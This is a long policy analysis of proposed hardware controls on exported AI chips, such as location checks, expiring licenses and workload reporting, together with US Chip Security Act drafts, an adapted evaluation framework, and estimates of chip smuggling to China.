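| Workload verification on the chip | The chip signs reports, and someone else approves its software | Totals, or a statement that the owner obeyed a rule | Check a limit, and in some designs enforce it | Counters deployed, secure versions on paper |
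| Monitoring of hosted models | The company that runs the model | Users' requests, which go to that company | Demand records or changes through the law | Deployed |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | The developer | Nothing new | Penalize a developer that cannot do it | Technically available for hosted models |
| Weights locked to approved hardware | The owner of the model | The chip's signed identity and state | Nothing, unless a law lets it decide which hardware counts | Parts deployed, on paper as a regulation |

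The chip control ratings draw on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which reviews twenty proposed mechanisms. Ansari rated them from published work, without testing any hardware, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

The table includes fixed performance limits for comparison. US export rules set performance thresholds, and a manufacturer can sell a slower chip that stays below them. This control needs no keys or reports from the chip after the sale, so there are no credentials for hackers to steal. But the same limit applies to a hospital in Malaysia and a military laboratory in China, and officials can't adjust it after the chip has shipped. The other chip controls are meant to distinguish between owners or uses, which requires keys, reports or both.

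### Location verification

A chip can't reliably find its own position by GPS, because the signals are too weak to reach the inside of a data center and are easy to fake, as Transformer explains. The most discussed method instead measures how long the chip takes to reply to a message. The chip signs its messages with an internal private key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key, so a valid signature shows which chip produced it. Engineers call a signed statement about a chip's identity or state an attestation. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organization, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors.

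The check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, a computer whose position the checker already trusts, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature with the chip's public key.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The reply time sets a maximum distance, since light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 10 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 km from the server.

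Suppose an exporter has permission to send a chip to Kuala Lumpur, which has a landmark server. A 20-millisecond reply would put the chip within 2,000 km, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, but not the southern tip of China's Hainan island, about 1,900 km away. A 5-millisecond reply would put it within 500 km, which rules out all of China. A 40-millisecond reply would not show whether the chip was in China, because a slow network could cause that delay even if the chip were in the next building.

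Indirect cable routes, busy networks and the time the chip needs to sign all cause errors in the same direction, making the chip look farther away than it is. An owner can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light. To make a smuggled chip look close, a cheater would have to extract its key and use it somewhere else, and much of the method's value depends on how hard that is.

The landmark server therefore has to be fairly near the data center. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 using servers rented from Google, so some existing machines could probably be used. IAPS also thought a systematic rollout might take as little as six months, which is plausible for a firmware update but far too short for a new chip design.

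The landmark server receives only the chip's identity and the delay, which are enough to place the chip within a circle on a map but not at an address. Over months, whoever stores the results would build up a fairly good inventory of which chips are in which region. A government with access to it could notice that a chip has moved or stopped responding, then question the exporter, refuse further export licenses or prosecute, but the chip would keep working.

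Inspections give the government an inventory of chips without using cryptographic keys, and so does a company's signed declaration that it still has its chips. Lawmakers also call this declaration an attestation, which is confusing because it is a person's promise, unrelated to a chip's signature.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a location check in commercial use. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips' performance across data centers, according to Infobae. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country the chips were in, but didn't say whether that would help against smuggling. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some overseas AI cloud providers to help prevent smuggling. The company also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export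 controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips, but a single leading developer may use that many for one large training run. Nvidia sets Fleet Intelligence as a condition for its customers and could change that condition, a choice it would lose under a legal requirement.

### Operating licenses and off-switches

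A smuggled chip that fails a location check still works. Requiring an operating license, which O'Gara and colleagues call "offline licensing", is meant to stop such a chip from working. The chip doesn't need a permanent connection to the issuer because the owner can deliver the license by any route.

Petrie has worked out one such design in some detail. He would spread thousands of small security blocks over the chip, each of which controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Ansari describes the parts, which would work together roughly like this:

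1. A block generates a random number from electrical noise in its own circuits.
2. The owner sends the number to the license issuer.
3. The issuer adds the amount of use it permits, signs the message with its private key and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the factory wrote into permanent memory, and checks that the random number is the one it generated.
5. If both are correct, the block adds the permitted amount to its usage allowance. The allowance falls as the chip computes, and when it reaches zero the block disables its piece of circuitry.

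Without the random number, an owner could reuse an old license forever. The chip has many blocks so that an attacker can't unlock it by disabling just one. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari puts the extra chip area at less than 1%. The weakness is that no single protective enclosure covers the blocks, so each is physically exposed on the surface of the chip.

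Key escrow for phones stored a secret where someone could steal it. Petrie's blocks contain no such secret because they check licenses with a public key, which can't be used to issue them. Issuing a license requires the issuer's private key, which could be held by a manufacturer, a government agency, or several bodies together. Under quorum authorization, for example, three of five key holders would have to agree before anyone could use it. The issuer learns which chips request more time, but nothing about the work they do.

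An off-switch can also work on command, but an owner can block the command by unplugging the network cable. Unplugging doesn't help with an expiring license, because the chip stops unless someone renews its permission. A government that holds the signing key could shut down a data center by not renewing its licenses. An honest owner's chips would also stop if the issuer made a mistake, lost its key or closed.

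No chip on sale has Petrie's blocks. Ansari classes on-chip metering, including this design, as needing research and development, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, and that it would take four more years before enough of them were in use. If development started in January 2027, enough chips would be in use between the middle of 2032 and the beginning of 2035. An off-switch in firmware might arrive sooner but would be easier to remove.

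### Workload verification and programmable guarantees

Some rules govern how owners use their chips. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). A Biden administration executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that regulators have relied on the companies' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

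Cloud companies could supply part of the missing evidence without any change to the chips. For billing, they already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and with how much power and network capacity. Classifiers, programs that sort activity into types, have used such records to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Power readings alone are even less precise, because a climate simulation can also keep a building full of chips busy for weeks. These methods need no keys, and the government learns whatever the law requires the cloud company to report.

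Such companies have begun to face more legal requirements. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A location check can't detect this practice, because the rented chips are where they are supposed to be.

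Chips could also report their own usage. A verifier would check the size of a training run by adding up signed operation totals from each chip. The H100 already tracks its operations, instructions, memory accesses and power use. It performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in AI training, so a cluster of 100,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed. Each chip would report only 10²¹ operations, the same as if it had spent those days on unrelated small jobs, so the verifier would also need to know which chips were working together.

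O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips. If a chip exchanges data only with other chips that can prove their identity, a verifier can check the makeup of the whole cluster. A regulator could also limit how many chips may connect, which would make the largest training runs impossible while leaving each chip usable.

The counters on today's chips are a poor way to enforce a rule against someone who wants to break it, because engineers designed them for debugging and an owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest option against a determined cheater.

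The FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee") proposals are meant to solve this. Petrie and colleagues would put a second processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All instructions and data to and from the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could count operations without double-counting and apply rules to them. Because the rules are software, an authority could begin by requiring a report on any run above a threshold, and later cap the number of connected chips, without replacing the hardware.

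That makes it hard to say in advance what a government could do with FlexHEG. Under a reporting rule, only a signed statement has to leave the enclosure, such as one that a run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Under an enforcement rule, the same processor can shut the chip off. The chip needs one key to sign its reports, but the key that approves new rules matters more, because whoever holds it decides whether the device reports or enforces. The owner also has to accept a device that handles all data in readable form on its way to the chip, even if it never passes any of it on.

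Petrie and colleagues recommend basing the processor on open-source security designs, so that outsiders can inspect them. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is a single point of failure. Nobody has published figures on how much the enclosed processor would slow the chip. Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and developing enclosed processors for cases that need more assurance. This division seems sensible, but it provides nothing strong enough for chips held by an unfriendly owner until enclosed processors exist.

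### Controls on the model

Many of the most capable models run only on servers that their developer controls or rents. The developer holds the weights and controls who can log in. It can normally read and store customers' requests and the model's answers, scan them for signs of misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, and close accounts. A government has no direct access, but it can demand records through legal process or forbid the company to serve certain customers. This arrangement is already in everyday use, and it is much like the one investigators had with telephone companies before users held their own encryption keys.

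A stricter proposal would require developers to be able to shut down their models. California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down customers' use of their machines for such models. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

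Under SB 1047, developers rather than the state would have controlled the ability to shut down a model, and California's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the law. The shutdown requirement did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. If a company publishes its weights for anyone to download, it cannot shut down the copies that other people run on their own machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

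A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require them to be able to shut down their models. In Europe, the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This is more a power over sales than a technical means of shutting a model down.

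Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November 2026 for federal authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, so the federal government apparently has no general power to do this. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was meanwhile reworking the FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill, to expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. The reported changes did not include a shutdown duty.

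Developers could also lock the weights to particular hardware by encrypting them and keeping the key on a server. To run the model, a chip sends the server an attestation of its identity and firmware. If the chip is on the approved list and its firmware is unaltered, the server sends the key in a form that only that chip can decrypt. The chip then decrypts the weights in protected memory, where even the machine's operator should not be able to read them.

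Locking a model's weights to a list of approved chips serves the same purpose as ordinary encryption, since the key protects the owner's property from thieves. Nvidia's recent data center chips have the protected memory and attestation that this requires, and companies use them to protect confidential data. As a regulation, the lock is still only a proposal. It would give a government power only if the government could decide which chips are on the list, in which case a model's owner could not run it on any others. The lock also has no effect on a model whose weights are already public.

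### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress has made the most progress on location checks. The *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025), a House bill that Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would have made the Commerce Department require location verification on every covered chip before export. On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to replace that text with a substitute (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The substitute gives Commerce more choice and more time. The table compares the introduced bill with the passages of the substitute that Rehman quotes.

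| | Introduced, May 2025 | Substitute, March 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | A mechanism that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it |
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Reports to Commerce | License holders report credible information that a chip has moved or that someone has tampered with it | Companies report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be |
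| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| After the study | Commerce "shall" require those it finds appropriate, within two years | Commerce "may" require them, within two years |

The most important change is in the first row: the introduced text calls for a mechanism on the chip, while the substitute accepts several alternatives. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. Under the substitute, an exporter could comply without any new software on the chip, if Commerce allowed it. The change predates the committee vote, since a July 2025 draft on file with the House Rules Committee already listed audits, company certifications and signal checks.

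The substitute strengthened the reporting rule in one way. The introduced text required a company to report only what it learned, but under the substitute, a chip going silent can be enough to start the process, after a reasonable time for repairs.

Huizenga offered another version, dated June 28, 2026, as an amendment to the House defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have Commerce report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days of enactment, propose rules within 270 days and issue the final rule within a year. If the president signed it on the last day of 2026, the final rule would be due on December 31, 2027. The requirement would also have to be consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, and the department would no longer have to include reporting by companies.

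The amendment describes the permitted mechanisms more exactly. Audits must take place at the end user's approved site. Attestations must come from a company headquartered in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. An American company must also show continuous control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. This option would suit an American cloud company with data centers abroad. Signal checks must use a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware. Commerce may also accept other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

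Commerce could keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, and could require anyone in the supply chain to provide information for it. The amendment covers only data center products and exempts chips in the United States. It also lets Commerce waive the requirements if the department finds, among other things, that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

The various texts treat off-switches differently. The introduced bill did not mandate one, but it would have required Commerce to study workload verification and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The second phrase could easily describe an off-switch, and Commerce would have had to require any method it found appropriate. The introduced text does not prohibit such features, although CSIS describes the draft as doing so.

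The June amendment drops both items from the study. It adds that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (making a chip work only in certain places), or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. This reassures chip companies, but it is weaker than a ban because it means only that Congress is not ordering a kill switch. If Commerce wanted one, it could argue that it was still allowed to require it, either under the power to require "enhanced" mechanisms or under its existing powers over exports, which the amendment leaves alone. Opponents would answer that Congress had made its wishes clear, and a court might well agree.

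*Tech* (2026), on the site of the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported on July 15 that the Senate's version of the defense bill would also include the Chip Security Act, along with two other bills on chip exports. Tim Scott of the Senate Banking Committee was the last committee chairman to agree, on December 3. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the three bills had undergone "minimal changes", and that the act would have Commerce require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad. As of December 4, 2026, the final text of the defense bill was not public and neither chamber had voted on it. The Chip Security Act will probably become law soon, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

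### Foster's licensing plan

The licensing bill that Representative Foster plans for 2027 would revive the stricter half of his 2025 plan. So far he has only announced it, and the main design questions remain open. A one-time license that the chip checks at installation would work like a product activation code, and a chip smuggled later would keep running. A license that expires every month would stop that chip from running, but every owner would depend on the issuer for as long as the chip is in use. Foster has not said who would hold the signing key. It also matters whether the check would be in firmware, which companies could add to existing chips, or in new circuits like Petrie's, which would take years.

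The politics have become more favorable to Foster. Democrats won the House and Senate in November 2026 and will have at least 259 House seats. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned after reports about his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, and Foster says the scandal has increased support among his colleagues for checking where chips are. That support may not extend to switching chips off. President Trump, who could veto a bill, helped Huang get his job back.

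## How must the encryption questions be reworded for AI chips?

Every proposal in the encryption debate aimed to let investigators read something, so Question 1 on the Academies list judges an approach by how much readable data it gives them. Location checks and operating licenses don't give anyone readable data, so they would fail the question as written, however much they helped export enforcement. Most of the other questions need only their nouns changed. But they treat a device's owner mainly as someone to protect, and the Carnegie principles assume that the police physically have the device. Neither assumption holds for an exported chip.

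### Three aims instead of one

A government may want to learn a fact about a chip, such as which country it is in or whether its owner still has it, or about the chip's workload, such as how many operations a training run used. Or it may want to stop the chip or slow it down. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the Chip Security Act, described the mildest of these aims when she said, according to Eastland, that officials should tag exported chips "so we can tell what country it goes to."

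Both critics and supporters tend to conflate the aims. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the Chinese cyber regulator's claim that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology", as if these were one feature. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, although the clause it quotes only establishes that the bill does not require them.

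The harm a technical fault does depends on the aim of the check. Suppose a government checks 100,000 chips a day and 0.1% of the checks, or 100 a day, wrongly fail. If the aim is to learn where the chips are, the server can measure again, and at worst an official sends 100 unnecessary emails. If the aim is to stop chips that fail the check, 100 working chips shut down every day. Chips in a large training run work together, so a few shutdowns can interrupt all the others. O'Gara and colleagues similarly warn that false alarms from tamper sensors could cause real trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips, even if they were rare on each chip. A false reading of a workload might lead a regulator to accuse a company of hiding a training run, and the company might have to reveal more about its work to clear itself than the regulator first asked for.

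The harm an abusive official could do also depends on the aim of the control. A list of chip locations shows roughly how much computing capacity a company has and where. Workload reports, even ones with only totals, could reveal to a rival when a new model is coming. An official with the power to stop chips could shut down a bank or hospital that depends on them.

Ansari sorts the twenty mechanisms by function into monitoring, verification and enforcement, which suits a regulator choosing tools. Sorting them by what the government gets is more useful for judging risk, because a location check and a count of operations can both verify a claim but reveal different things about the owner.

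Supporters also need to choose an aim that matches their fear. Foster told Reuters he worried that the Chinese military would use large arrays of chips to design weapons. A location check could show that the chips had probably left Malaysia, but not that anyone was designing weapons with them. Supporters who justify the check by the danger of Chinese weapons have to explain how knowing where the chips are would lead to fewer weapons.

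### When the owner is the adversary

In most of the nine Carnegie scenarios, someone other than the owner, such as a border officer, a hacker or a spouse, is trying to get into a phone. The owner is the opponent only in scenario 4, where a suspect tries to keep the police out. That is the main case for chip controls. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly protected users' secrets, while checking compliance requires a threat model "in which the users themselves could be attackers." The chip is in the user's building, where he can open the case, cut the network cable and take as long as he likes.

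AI chip controls reverse the purpose of some familiar security features. The hidden key in a phone protects its owner from thieves, but the key that signs an exported chip's location replies has to stay hidden from the chip's owner, who could otherwise copy it into a machine in another country. CSIS noticed that a draft of the Chip Security Act did not specify how officials would verify a chip's location if someone had broken into its secure area, or what they would do to users who faked the signal. These cases would be rare under a law meant to protect owners, but they are the ones this law is meant to address.

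Owners differ in how hard they would try. O'Gara and colleagues borrow three settings from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues:

- Minimally adversarial: owners spend little on attacks and are very averse to discovery.
- Covertly adversarial: owners will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid discovery.
- Openly adversarial: owners will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out.

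A big American cloud company probably belongs in the mildest setting, and a broker in Malaysia who wants to keep importing chips belongs in the covert one. A military laboratory in China that already has its chips may be openly adversarial, since Washington has no future export licenses to deny it. The same chip could pass through all three owners, so the name on the export license doesn't reliably show how much protection the chip needs.

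How much protection is enough depends on the setting. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-evident if it lets an inspector notice tampering quickly and cheaply, and tamper-proof if no relevant attacker could defeat it. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard, as it is for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. That standard is reasonable for a treaty, because a government that breaks the seals has to answer to the other parties. But a smuggler's customer who expects no inspection loses nothing by breaking them.

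Most owners, however, will obey the rules, and they have valuable models and customers' data on their chips. So the reworded questions have to consider both how an owner might cheat and how the control might hurt the owner. O'Gara and colleagues suggest, for example, that if an owner delays a chip's replies until their timing can no longer rule out a forbidden country, regulators could assume the chip is in one. This rule would make delay useless to a cheater, but it would also penalize an honest data center that has a slow connection or is near the border of a restricted country.

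### The Carnegie narrowing, branch by branch

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace group chose one side at each of six branches to arrive at seized phones, which it called the "easiest of cases". The table shows where the four families of AI controls fall on those branches.

| Branch | Carnegie's choice | Location verification | Operating licenses | Workload verification | Controls on models |
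|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Domestic | Chips abroad | Chips abroad, perhaps also at home | Either | Mostly domestic developers |
| Data | At rest | None, only a signed reply | None, only a permission | In use, ideally as totals | Stored weights and users' requests |
| Device | Phone | Data center chip | Data center chip | Data center chip or cluster | Company servers |
| Method | Built-in key | Mostly a software or firmware update | New circuits, or weaker firmware | Existing counters, or a new processor | The company's own software |
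| Key | On the device | On the chip | With the issuer | On the chip, with a separate key for approving rules | With the company |
| Access | Physical control | Remote, unless inspectors visit | Without possession | Mostly remote | The company already has it |

**Target.** An August 2025 amendment on file with the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required location verification before anyone exported a chip, re-exported it, or transferred it within a foreign country. The Carnegie group had set foreign targets aside partly because intelligence agencies may have options that the police do not. The same reasoning applies to chips and somewhat weakens the case for new controls. If American agencies can already find some smuggled chips by other means, a location check should be credited only with the additional chips it finds. But although the chips are abroad, the legal duty falls on exporters,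 whom American law can reach.

**Data.** A location reply is neither stored data nor a private message, and a workload is data in use, meaning the numbers a chip is processing. The group rejected access to data in motion partly because stored message keys would attract criminals and spies. For chips, the equivalent questions are whether a control creates a new lasting record and who keeps it. A location system produces a map of computing capacity, and workload reports could form a history of every customer's projects.

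**Device.** The group chose phones partly because their users are less free than laptop owners to change the software, and partly because a few cellular companies operate under one national regulator. The second reason applies better to AI chips than the first, because only a few companies design the chips, while data centers have trained staff and can run what they like on their servers. O'Gara and colleagues cite 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centers. Owners with those skills may well be able to interfere with a chip's security too.

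**Method.** One objection to opening phones with software updates was that a suspect who knows about the investigation will refuse them. A buyer who plans to smuggle chips knows to avoid monitoring from the start. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as an open-source program that runs on the customer's server and sends data from the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. An owner who can remove the program can stop its reports, and Nvidia would learn only that they had stopped.

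Separately from its eight questions, the National Academies committee asked whether a mandate would exempt devices already in use or make people retire them. The same question applies to older AI chips. Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but its signed attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to TecnoAndroid.

**Key.** The group preferred a key on the phone because a thief who broke into a central store could open every phone. A location check passes this test because each chip signs with its own key. An operating license fails it because the issuer needs a private key that works for all chips. A thief with that key could issue licenses to smuggled chips, which would defeat the government's purpose without directly hurting honest owners. If the off-switch worked on command instead, the thief could shut down honest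 owners' chips. Question 2 covers what would happen if someone stole the access credentials, and for chips it has to cover separately what the thief could unlock and what he could stop.

**Access.** Only inspections give the government anything like physical control of a chip. Remote access to chips can also mean renting them from another country. The Commerce Department's new rules on such access took effect on November 19, 2026, TecnoAndroid reports. The Remote Access Security Act would write the department's authority over it into law, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A June 2026 amendment on file with the House Rules Committee (2026) calls for ways to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted "or accessed" a chip. The words "or accessed" appear to cover a chip that has never moved.

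Most of this doesn't apply to models that run on a company's own servers. They resemble the cloud storage that the Carnegie group set aside, because a government can order the company to change the model and doesn't need a built-in function.

### Does it matter that the government does not hold the chip?

The table suggests an argument against chip controls. The Carnegie group considered access to phones tractable because the police hold the seized phone. The US government does not hold the chips it wants to check, so anyone who trusts the group's reasoning should put chip controls with the proposals it set aside.

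The argument overstates what the group found. Physical control was one of six choices, and even with all six in place the group did not conclude that any existing scheme was viable. But possession was important because it limited the scale of access, since officers can open only the phones they have seized, and it kept suspects from interfering with those phones.

How much a limit on scale matters depends on what the control is for. Location checks are meant to cover every exported chip at once, and they expose nobody's messages, but a government that could stop every exported chip at once would have a weapon. Savage's design for phones required a time delay as well as physical possession, and a designer could slow off-switches in a similar way. If the system could stop no more than 100 chips a day, a thief or an angry official would need 1,000 days to stop 100,000. This would not work for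 expiring licenses, because the issuer can stop any chip by not renewing its license. Expiring licenses would need a long grace period instead, which would also help smugglers.

Supporters of chip controls can answer that inspections restore possession. Drafts of the Chip Security Act allow inspections, and Nvidia has promised them. However, TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed its enforcement procedures or any penalties.

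An inspection gives the government only temporary access to a chip, but that may be enough for learning where chips are, because the government can know that a chip is missing without finding it. It doesn't need to check every chip either. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data center are missing. An inspector who looks for 300 chips chosen at random from the inventory has about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing, since the chance that all 300 are there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The police can't sample in this way, because they need the contents of one particular phone.

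The calculation assumes that the visit takes place and that the owner can't borrow chips beforehand to fill the gaps. Letting American companies certify their own chips comes closer to real possession, because the chips stay with a party the government trusts, but it doesn't help with foreign companies' chips.

Another reply, that AI chips are few and sit in known buildings, is largely true of the biggest training clusters, which only a handful of developers can afford. These clusters would also be hard to hide, because infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat, as Ansari notes. The reply is weaker for smuggled chips, which can be outside any known data center. Transformer reports that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell H100s. O'Gara and colleagues also ask whether location checks could work for millions of chips, so AI chips are few only in comparison with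 phones.

The argument that a location signal reveals little is a convincing answer to privacy concerns if the signal is all that leaves the data center. Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia other readings from the chips, so a law should specify which data it requires. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group, objects that built-in location verification would create new vulnerabilities. The argument does not address this objection, nor does it help a regulator who suspects that the signal is false.

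The lack of physical possession is a serious objection to off-switches, because one institution could stop machines it has never seen. For location checks, it is mainly a reason to doubt the results, and inspections can reduce that doubt. Workload verification has milder forms of both problems if the chip only reports, but it has the full problem of an off-switch if the same processor can also enforce rules.

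### The reworded questions, principles and scenarios

Two of the Carnegie principles, specificity and authorization, need more than a change of terms to apply to AI chips. Specificity meant that a way into one phone opened only that phone. A location check is supposed to cover every exported chip, so the principle has to limit the kind of power a control gives as well as the number of devices it reaches. Authorization meant a warrant against a particular suspect. A location check applies to every buyer without suspicion, so it is closer to a permit condition that the buyer accepts with the purchase. An order to stop a chip is closer to a seizure, and there is still a case for requiring something like a warrant.

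An evaluator should first name one control, one aim and the kind of owner it has to work against, and then ask the following.

**Questions**

1. How reliably would the control establish the fact or stop the chip, at the scale and speed its supporters need, if the owner resists? For how long?
2. How would it affect the security of the chip, the data on it, and every data center with the same design? What could a thief unlock, and what could he stop?
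3. What could officials learn about owners and their customers, or do to them, beyond the stated purpose?
4. How would it affect chip sales, cloud services and innovation?
5. What would it cost to build, run and inspect, and who would pay?
6. Does it fit existing export law and the government's other goals?
7. How would foreign buyers and governments respond, and could the target get chips without the control?
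8. Could independent people check, during use, that the control still works, catches diversion and does not punish honest owners?

**Principles**

- Utility: it helps with a demonstrated problem, beyond what existing enforcement achieves.
- Equity: it does not burden small firms or particular countries without good reason.
- Specificity: nobody could turn a check on a fact into a way to read workloads or stop chips, or turn a way to stop one chip against many.
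- Focus: it does not appreciably weaken security for owners who obey the rules.
- Authorization: the law says who may demand each kind of information, and stopping a chip requires a separate, independent decision.
- Limitation: it covers only the chips, places and uses that justify it.
- Auditability: every check, refusal and shutdown leaves a record that overseers, and eventually the owner, can see.
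- Transparency, evaluation and oversight: the government publishes how many diversions, false alarms and shutdowns there were.

**Scenarios**

| Carnegie scenario | Version for AI chips |
|---|---|
| 1. International border | A foreign government seizes chips or demands the records of the checks. |
| 2. Remote access | Hackers use the control to spy on or stop chips in bulk. |
| 3. Individual misuse | A rival or a dismissed technician uses it against one data center. |
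| 4. Disabling by a suspect | The owner tries to make a diverted chip pass the check or run without a license. |
| 5. Supply chain | A hostile government plants compromised chips, firmware or landmark servers. |
| 6. Insider threat | Someone at the chipmaker, the license issuer or the Commerce Department leaks records or misuses a key. |
| 7. Local policing | Other agencies or allied governments get the same capability. |
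| 8. Technology competition | American chips must have the control, and foreign chips need not. |
| 9. Human and civil rights | A repressive government uses the control, or a copy of it, against a university or a news organization. |

For each scenario, the evaluator should ask how many chips it would affect, for how long, and how much worse it would be than the risks chip owners face today.

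## Would the controls achieve their purpose, and for how long?

The reworded Question 1 is how reliably a control would establish a fact about a chip, or stop the chip, if the owner resists, and for how long. Under the Carnegie group's utility principle, supporters must first show that the problem exists and that the control would reduce it by more than existing enforcement does.

### How many chips reach China illegally?

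Nvidia no longer denies that its chips are smuggled. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes Huang telling the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled*, he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted anything.

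Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from the Georgetown center that Matheny founded, calls the diversion of chips "indisputable" and its exact volume unknown. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion for 2024. The dollar range seems to reflect only uncertainty about prices, at roughly $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. The number of chips is far less certain. CNAS (2025), a Washington defense think tank, gave 140,000 as the median of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) says only that tens of thousands are smuggled each year.

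Other figures come from tracing particular buyers and shipments. The Financial Times' figure of $1 billion in three months would amount to $4 billion a year at the same pace. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, mapped routes through universities and Southeast Asian ports, as well as the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion in chips. The largest allegation concerns Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed and no relation of Nvidia's chief executive. According to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), Reuters reported that she had helped at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips reach Chinese companies. That would be 150,000 to 210,000 chips at the prices implied by the 2024 estimate. Megaspeed says it obeys export law, and Nvidia says it has found no evidence that the company smuggled chips. These sums can't be added, because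 several may describe the same shipments and some of an importer's purchases may not have gone to China.

The criminal cases are firmer but much smaller. TRT World reported that by December 2025, US prosecutors had charged smuggling rings accused of trying to send China more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. El Español reported that on October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending China servers worth over $300 million, using shipping documents for Malaysia and Singapore. A March 2026 letter published by Senator Tom Cotton's office cites the arrest of employees of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, over alleged sales to China. Singapore has a fraud case against three people over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

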